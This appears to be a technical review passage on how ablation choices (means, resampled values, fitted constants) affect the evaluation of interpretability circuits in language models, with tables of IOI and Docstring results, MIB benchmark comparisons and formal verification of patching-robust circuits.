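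For IOI, they ran the model on 100,000 test prompts and kept all 884 that it got wrong and 10,000 that it got right. For Docstring, they used 10,000 prompts, and the model got 3,536 wrong. They tested the manual circuits and circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG on both tasks. They tested circuits from Edge Pruning only on IOI, because Edge Pruning's official code doesn't support attention-only models. The replacement values were means, values from individual prompts, or constants fitted to each finished circuit by minimizing the KL divergence from the full model.

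The manual circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors when ablated values were replaced with means, 40.6% with resampled values and 10.0% with fitted constants. With fitted constants, it reproduced nearly 100% of the model's correct answers.

One possible explanation is that the model's preference for its top answer tends to be weak when it is wrong, so any small disturbance could change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with prompts that the model answered correctly and on which the strength of this preference was within 0.1 logits. They found partners for 805 of the 884 IOI errors and for all but two of the Docstring errors. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of right answers that the circuit reproduced on these paired prompts, and the second is the percentage of errors it reproduced.

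| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | 94.9 / 14.8 | 71.3 / 40.0 | 98.4 / 10.2 |
| IOI, ACDC | 91.1 / 11.3 | 80.9 / 24.1 | 96.3 / 8.3 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 81.9 / 42.4 | 73.4 / 51.8 | 92.3 / 45.8 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 93.0 / 11.1 | 84.3 / 17.3 | 92.7 / 15.4 |
| Docstring, manual | 72.9 / 35.8 | 43.4 / 38.9 | 77.3 / 42.4 |
| Docstring, ACDC (threshold 0.005) | 61.6 / 53.3 | 65.4 / 56.3 | 79.6 / 41.5 |
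| Docstring, ACDC (threshold 0.02) | 71.1 / 37.2 | 54.3 / 41.9 | 73.9 / 39.0 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 56.7 / 69.4 | 57.3 / 66.3 | 85.9 / 60.0 |

The closeness of the model's decisions can't be the main explanation for IOI, since every circuit for that task still reproduced right answers much more often than errors when both were equally close. With mean ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the close right answers and only 14.8% of the equally close wrong ones.

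### What the constants changed

Compared with means, fitted constants raised agreement on right answers for seven of the eight circuits in the table, while agreement on errors rose for four and fell for the other four. So the constants don't always make a circuit better at the task and worse at imitating the model. The manual Docstring circuit improved on both measures, from 72.9% to 77.3% on right answers and from 35.8% to 42.4% on errors, as did the EAP-IG circuit for IOI.

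Resampling makes the circuits wrong more often in general, which is mostly why it seems to do best on IOI errors. There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce a right answer has given the wrong name. With resampled values, the manual circuit gave the wrong name on 40.0% of the prompts the model gets wrong, but also on 28.7% of the equally close prompts the model gets right. With fitted constants, the figures were 10.2% and 1.6%.

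The difference between these two rates roughly measures how closely a circuit's mistakes match the model's. For the manual circuit, it was 11.3 percentage points with resampled values, 9.7 with means and 8.6 with constants. For the EAP-IG circuit, it rose from 24.3 points with means to 38.1 with constants. By this measure, optimal ablation only slightly reduced the manual circuit's agreement with the model and brought the EAP-IG circuit's behaviour closer to the model's.

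On IOI, Zhang and colleagues computed separate means for each template, so the means, unlike the constants, carry information about which template the current prompt uses. If the model makes more mistakes on some templates than on others, that information could help a circuit reproduce those mistakes. Losing it may partly explain the drop from 15.2% to 10.0%, which amounts to about 46 errors.

The Docstring circuit from EAP-IG is the clearest case against the constants. Switching from means to constants lowered its agreement on errors from 69.4% to 60.0%, a loss of more than 300 of the 3,536 errors, even though its normalized faithfulness F rose from a mediocre 0.651 to an almost perfect 1.043. Missing components can't explain the fall, because both tests used the same circuit and differed only in the replacement values.

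It is less clear that the circuit explained the errors better when it ran with means. In that test it reproduced only 56.7% of the close right answers, so it was making many mistakes of its own. Some of these may have matched the model's by coincidence, particularly if both tend to confuse the correct argument with the same few others. The constants removed many of the circuit's own mistakes, and probably some of these coincidental matches too. But a score of 1.043 is still misleading when the circuit fails to reproduce two in five of the model's errors.

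### Why F can fall under optimal ablation

A circuit's F can also be lower with fitted constants than with means. This can happen for two reasons, even though optimal constants are guaranteed to give the lowest loss.

One reason F can fall is that the optimal constants minimize the KL divergence, whereas F depends on the logit gap between two answers. Suppose a circuit run with means gives too much probability to words that aren't names. Constants that raise both names' logits equally will reduce the divergence without changing the gap. If they instead narrow the gap slightly while raising both logits, F falls even though the circuit's predictions have come closer to the model's. F can also fall because the circuit's gap with means was larger than the full model's. If the gap is 4.6 with means, 4.0 with the optimal constants and 4.0 in the full model, and the empty circuit's gap is zero both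 times, F drops from 1.15 to a perfect 1.

The other reason is that the baseline moves, because the facts about the task that fitted constants carry can raise the empty circuit's score.

Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0. With means, the circuit scores 3.0 and the empty circuit scores 0. With constants, the circuit's score rises to 3.2, but the empty circuit's rises to 1.5.

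| | Model | Circuit | Empty circuit | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 |
| Constants | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 / 2.5 = 0.68 |

The circuit is closer to the model in the second row, and its score is lower. Rearranging the formula shows why:

1 − F = ( m(model) − m(circuit) ) / ( m(model) − m(empty) ).

The circuit's shortfall shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8, but the range that F divides it by shrinks proportionally more, from 4.0 to 2.5, so the shortfall grows from 25% of the range to 32%. A smaller range magnifies an overshoot in the same way. A higher baseline therefore moves F further from 1 in either direction unless the circuit improves enough to compensate.

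The lower score correctly reflects how much the circuit contributes beyond what the constants can do alone, which in this example is 1.7 logits instead of 3.0. But this means that values of F from different ablation rules aren't on the same scale, so researchers who compare rules should report the three averages behind each F.

The baseline should stay near zero under any rule on IOI, where the names are random, but it can shift a lot on tasks where some answers are much more common than others.

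### Rare errors and average loss

A simple explanation for the missing errors on IOI is that Δ is an average over prompts. Suppose that the model gives the wrong name a probability of 55% and the right name 45%, and that the circuit does the reverse. The circuit misses the error, but the divergence on that prompt is only 0.02. If 1% of prompts are like this, missing every one of them adds 0.0002 to Δ, about a thousandth of the 0.176 that Li and Janson's IOI circuits reached after a short fit. The model made errors on 135 of the 13,000 IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to fit their constants, so failing to preserve those errors would have barely raised the average divergence.

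Giving errors more weight improves agreement on them. When Zhang and colleagues made errors count for half of the loss in an ACDC search on IOI, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. In a normal set of 1,000 IOI prompts, the circuit would reproduce two or three more of the model's errors and about 76 fewer of its right answers. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts led to a similar trade-off, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers. These experiments changed which edges the search kept, so they don't show what the same weighting would do to fitted constants.

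The rarity of errors also can't be the whole explanation, because the problem persists where errors are common. The model gets about a third of the Docstring prompts wrong, including those used for fitting. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemma-2 2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the model got 38.4% of the prompts used to find the circuits wrong. The circuits still reproduced right answers more reliably than wrong ones, even though their matching score was 0.055, close to the ideal of zero.

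### Cleaning up the model's behaviour

A circuit may also fail to reproduce the model's errors because ablation removes components that work against the right answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this effect for zero ablation. With only the circuit active, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the other components were set to zero and in 3% when they were given resampled values. Zeroing the excluded components removes those that oppose the answer, so the answer's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The high score for zero ablation then has little to do with the circuit's quality.

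*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) makes the related point that a faithful circuit may still be incomplete, because it can lack important components that hurt the model's performance. These may include components that cause errors.

All ablation rules can clean up behaviour in this way, but fitting the constants could strengthen the effect. Optimal constants should imitate the model, including its errors. But each constant is the same on every prompt, so it can't push towards the wrong name only where the model would choose it. If nearly all the model's answers are right, the best fixed adjustment is usually one that makes the circuit more reliably right. This explanation fits the results for the manual and ACDC circuits on IOI, where the constants raised agreement on right answers and lowered it on errors. It doesn't fit the results for Edge Pruning, where agreement on errors rose from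 11.1% to 15.4%.

On IOI, a circuit that misses one of the model's errors always gives the right answer, because that is the only other name. On Docstring, it can also make a different mistake. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future evaluations count these two outcomes separately. The clean-up explanation predicts that the errors the EAP-IG circuit loses under optimal ablation turn into right answers, and separate counts would show how many do.

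### The components that cause the errors

The strongest evidence concerns what the manual IOI circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a token position for those that would restore the model's errors when added to the circuit. They used gradients to pick promising additions, then tested them on all the training prompts. They favoured circuits that reproduced more errors, and penalized large extensions and losses of more than half a percentage point on right answers.

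The final extension added 63 combinations to the original 26. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's 225 errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on its right answers. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler explanations: the circuit's larger size and a constant preference for the repeated name. Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced only 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors. A fixed bonus for the repeated name, set to lose as many right answers as the extension did, reproduced 20.4%. The extension also increased agreement with resampled values, from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on right answers.

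Zhang and colleagues then traced how the added heads produce the wrong name. In the manual circuit, certain heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. The added heads bring in information about the object being given, which weakens this steering. Inserting only the altered steering signal into the manual circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. When they replaced the object information with information from a sentence about a "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of them. In fewer cases, heads in the first layer changed how the correct name was represented, which made it harder for the Name Movers to retrieve.

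An earlier paper, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), also found that the object matters. It looked for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from the full model. For IOI, it combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of resampled values. The average divergence was 5.15 and the highest was 14.64, and many of the worst cases involved a "kiss" or a "necklace". The paper suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the sentence is about something romantic. Its test doesn't separate the effect of missing components from that of misleading replacement values, since the resampled prompts could mention a different object. But Zhang and colleagues' experiments show directly that information about the object can change which name the model ranks higher.

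The constants used in optimal ablation carry no information about which object is in the sentence. If an error depends on the object, and the circuit excludes the heads that carry this information, no choice of constants can reliably reproduce the error. The manual circuit's poor agreement on errors under optimal ablation therefore mainly reflects the circuit's incompleteness, not a flaw in the method. Agreement was also poor under mean ablation. The flaw is in scores such as F and Δ, which can look good despite the missing heads.

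Replacement values can raise agreement on the model's errors without restoring any mechanism. Zhang and colleagues took means and resampled values from prompts that the model gets wrong. This increased agreement on IOI errors, but simply raising the logit of the repeated name worked equally well or better, with about the same loss of right answers. With Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge, they added a fitted bias to the logit of each answer option. On 169 validation questions, agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% where the model was wrong and from 59.3% to 70.3% where it was right. The bias was the same for every question, so it gave the circuit no information about any particular one. Fitted constants inside the network could have a similar effect on any task where the model tends to favour certain answers.

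## Scoring a circuit under replacement values it was not fitted to

Replacement values affect which edges the search keeps in a circuit, and they determine the finished circuit's score. Li and Janson use fitted constants for both, so the Δ they report for a circuit is the same quantity that their search minimized, apart from the penalty on size.

Any replacement rule has this problem to some extent. A search that uses means as replacement values also favours edges that score well with means, but the means don't change to suit the edges. Fitted constants do, so the search can keep a circuit that lacks something important if some set of constants makes up for it. Li and Janson's final refit doesn't help, because it minimizes Δ again.

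### What new prompts can and can't correct

A search that compares many options on the same prompts will pick some that did well by luck. For example, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) changed how a circuit is assembled from its edge scores, and tuned one setting separately for each model and task. For Gemma-2 2B on multiple-choice questions, their method improved the matching score, where zero is best, from 0.123 to 0.105 on the 50 prompts used for tuning, but slightly worsened it on the test prompts, from 0.088 to 0.091. The gain on the tuning prompts was probably chance, because there were so few of them.

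Testing on new prompts exposes this kind of error and would also expose constants that had overfitted the training prompts. But the circuit still runs with the same constants, so if they make it work through a path that the intact model doesn't use, it will work the same way on new prompts from the task, as the false circuit through component U would.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of how widely a circuit applies, using prompts from other variants of the same task. A circuit fails only if it scores lower than the circuit found directly on the new variant by more than chance variation, which had a median of 5.6 points. The same design would work equally well for testing a circuit under new replacement values, which is the only direct way to learn whether its score depends on the values it was fitted to.

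### How MIB separates search from scoring

In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues use fitted constants only to search for circuits. They rank edges with edge attribution patching (EAP), using fitted constants, means or values from matched prompts as replacements. From each ranking they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the graph to all of it. They then score every circuit with values from matched prompts, whichever replacements they used for the ranking.

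Each prompt has a fixed matched prompt, so every method is tested on the same pairs. For example, an original IOI sentence might begin with Nick and John and then have Nick offer someone a nail. The matched sentence would begin with the same two names but have Bob offer the nail. For multiple-choice questions, the matched prompt can change the labels or the order of the answers.

The benchmark includes fitted constants for only three combinations of model and task, plus a small model with a known circuit, because fitting them takes too long on the larger models. The first three columns of results show the matching score, where lower is better, while higher is better in the last column.

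| Values used in the search | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual values gave the best matching score in all three cases. On IOI, their margin was wide in GPT-2 small but very narrow in Qwen. On a second, private set of test prompts, the constants were slightly better on multiple choice (0.11 compared with 0.12).

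Results are less consistent for the performance score, where higher is better. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the score was 1.20 with counterfactual values, 0.95 with constants and 0.29 with means. For Qwen on IOI, constants and means scored 0.70 and 0.71, while counterfactual values scored 0.26, about the same as a random ranking (0.28). On multiple choice, counterfactual values scored 0.85, and both constants and means scored 0.29. Constants therefore sometimes led to better circuits than counterfactual values, even though the scoring used counterfactual values.

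Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do well because a search that uses them resembles the scoring more closely. The IOI prompts suggest a possible reason. The matched sentence still contains both original names, so the excluded edges can supply them during scoring, and the circuit only has to determine which name is the answer. Constants and means contain neither name, so a search that uses them also has to find the edges that carry the names, even though including those edges does not raise the score. This would explain why constants and means did almost equally badly in GPT-2 small, but not why all three rules did about equally well in Qwen.

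The model with the known circuit allows a test without this advantage. It has six layers with four heads each, and Mueller and colleagues trained it to carry out IOI with a particular set of edges. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it, so scoring requires no replacement values. Here, means and constants did slightly better than counterfactual values. This suggests that counterfactual values lead elsewhere partly because the same rule is used both to find the circuit and to score it. But the difference is only 0.04 or 0.05 on one small model. Two refinements of EAP, both with counterfactual values, scored 0.71 and 0.81, so the details of the attribution method mattered at least as much.

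These results are a weak test of optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues fitted each component's constant separately, and they minimized the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task data instead of the divergence from the full model. They then used the constants only in EAP's linear estimate of each edge's effect. They also ran Li and Janson's search algorithm, but with counterfactual values, because fitting the constants during the search would have taken too much computation.

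Mueller and colleagues score with matched prompts because each component then receives a value it would take on some input, which a constant or added noise doesn't guarantee. The combination of values may still not occur on any input. They also acknowledge that the matched prompt largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

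### The same circuits under different rules

The table shows F under each rule for the eight circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested. None of these circuits came from a search with fitted constants. The resampled values came from matched prompts.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
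| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, manual | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC (threshold 0.005) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, ACDC (threshold 0.02) | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The average distance from 1 is 0.17 with means, 0.15 with resampled values and 0.05 with constants. The rule also changes which circuit looks best. Of the four Docstring circuits, the manual one is closest to 1 with constants and furthest from it with resampled values. (The resampling scores favour the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits, because Zhang and colleagues chose their sizes by requiring an F of at least 0.85 under resampling.)

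Fitted constants could bring the scores closer together by removing damage that affects some circuits more than others, or by compensating for whatever each circuit lacks. Either way, an F near 1 with fitted constants does little to distinguish a good circuit from a mediocre one, since nearly all of these circuits reach it. Some of the change in scores also comes from the baseline for F, which changes with the replacement rule.

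Circuits don't always become less faithful under replacement values they weren't fitted to. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how ESM-3, a language model for proteins, recognizes repeated stretches in a sequence. Circuits found with one kind of matched input remained about as faithful when scored with other kinds. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) audits fixed sets of attention heads under several kinds of replacement, without assuming that one circuit is correct for all of them.

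No published study appears to have scored circuits from Li and Janson's joint search with means, resampled values or matched prompts. MIB comes closest, but it used its constants only to guide attribution patching. Li and Janson did only the reverse, using fitted constants to score ACDC and EAP circuits that had been found with counterfactual values.

In the missing experiment, a worse score under resampling wouldn't be enough to show that the fitted constants had inflated a circuit's original score, because resampling adds misleading information to any circuit. A useful control would be circuits of the same size found using means as the replacement values, since they weren't selected under resampling either. If resampling lowered the scores of the circuits found with fitted constants much more, those circuits would probably be relying on their constants.

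### Best case, average and worst case

The rules differ partly in how many replacement values a circuit has to tolerate. Suppose that a circuit passes a test if its loss is no higher than some limit t. There are then three standards:

- **Best case:** the average loss over prompts is at most t for at least one set of constants. This is the standard in optimal ablation.
- **Average:** the loss is at most t when averaged over prompts and over values from other prompts. This is the standard in resample ablation.
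- **Worst case:** the loss is at most t on every prompt, for every replacement value in a given range.

If the range includes all the values from other prompts, a circuit that passes the worst-case test also passes the average test, because an average can't exceed its highest term. A circuit that passes the average test also passes the best-case test, because at least one of the values drawn must do as well as the average. (The constants have to be free to take that value, which may mean a separate constant for each token position.)

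Mean ablation doesn't have a fixed place in this order. A circuit could pass with every natural value and still fail with the mean, if the mean is a value that never occurs. Gao and colleagues, however, describe mean ablation as strictly weaker than the resampling condition in causal scrubbing.

A small example separates the three standards. Suppose that components G and H always have the same output, 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest. The network receives a number x and outputs

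x + max(0, g − h − 5),

where g and h are the outputs of G and H. They are always equal, so the intact network simply outputs x. Now take a circuit that keeps everything except G.

| Standard | Values that replace g | Effect on the output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 | None | 0 |
| Average | 0 on 90% of runs, 10 on 10% | 5 too high on 9% of runs | 2.25 on average |
| Worst case | Any value from 0 to 10 | 5 too high if g is 10 and h is 0 | 25 at most |

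With a limit of 1, the circuit passes the first test with a score of zero and fails the other two. Any constant up to 5 gives the same score, including the mean, 1, so the zero isn't due to careful fitting. The failures show that the circuit's behaviour depends on what G supplies, which can't be seen from the best-case score. They don't show that the circuit computes the wrong thing, because the intact network does output x and the errors occur only when G and H disagree, which never happens in normal operation.

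### Circuits that tolerate every value in a range

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to prove that a circuit meets a worst-case standard. They call a circuit patching-robust if, for every image x in a small reference set,

‖ circuit(x, α) − full model(x) ‖ ≤ δ for every α that can occur.

α is the set of values given to the excluded components, and δ is the largest acceptable difference in the output. A set of values can occur if the full network produces it on some image z from a chosen region. In the experiments, this region contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. All the values in α come from the same z, so they are consistent with one another.

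The region contains too many images to test one by one, so Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, which calculates limits on how much a network's output can change as its input varies within a region. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Verifiers normally analyse a single network, whereas this property involves both the full network and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join two copies into one network:

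1. The first copy is the full network, and it runs on z.
2. The second copy runs the circuit on x. Wherever a component is excluded, it takes that component's value from the first copy.
3. The verifier holds x essentially fixed, lets z vary over the whole region, and checks that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output on x. For classifiers, the output compared is the logit of the correct class.

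The search starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier can certify the smaller circuit. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with zeros and means as replacement values, requiring only that the difference stay within δ for those values. They then checked the finished circuits with the verifier.

The experiments covered four image networks with between 8 and 72 components. Each group of numbers in the table gives the results for searches with zeros, means and certification, in that order.

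| Network's task | Components | Average circuit size | Circuits that were patching-robust | Average time for the certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 58% / 56% / 100% | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 38% / 41% / 100% | 48 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 46% / 33% / 100% | 90 minutes |
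| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 57% / 63% / 100% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits always pass, by construction. About half of the circuits found with zeros or means failed, although they had matched the network with the values used in the search. The certified circuits were about the same size, so the extra robustness didn't require many more components. These percentages exclude cases where the verifier timed out on the circuits found with zeros or means, which happened in 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases.

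The method is still far from usable on language models. The searches with zeros and means typically took less than a second. The largest of these networks has only 72 components, compared with 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Each circuit also explains only three images, and the CIFAR-10 circuits keep about nine tenths of the filters, so they exclude little of the network. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for the most advanced models, but expect the method to scale as verifiers improve.

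Another limitation is that z is always close to x, so the replacement values retain most of the information about the image. If ε were zero, every excluded component would receive its normal value, and even an empty circuit would pass. Widening the range makes the test harder: on MNIST, the average certified circuit grew from 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05. At the widest range, only about 1% of the circuits found with zeros or means passed.

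The certified test is therefore a worst-case form of counterfactual ablation in which the matched inputs are almost identical to the original. It doesn't cover the values that resampling would take from unrelated inputs, so a circuit could pass it and still fail under resampling. For example, the circuit without G would pass the certified test if no small change to the input could move G's output from 0 to 10.

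### Choosing a standard

The best-case standard tests whether a circuit's information could be enough for the model to do the task. It is especially useful for rejecting circuits, because a circuit that fails it must also fail the average test and any worst-case test that covers the natural values. A circuit that passes must still pass one of the harder tests before researchers conclude that the model normally works this way.

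The average standard suits the claim that the rest of the network doesn't matter on ordinary prompts, but it is harsh on circuits meant only as approximations.

The worst-case standard suits claims that have to hold without exception, such as a safety argument that relies on a circuit to predict what a network will do. The range has to cover whatever might happen in use, and a certificate for tiny changes to three images covers very little of that. For language models, researchers can currently only search for failures, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did for IOI in their earlier test. The highest divergence they found is only a lower bound on the worst case, because combinations they didn't try could be worse.
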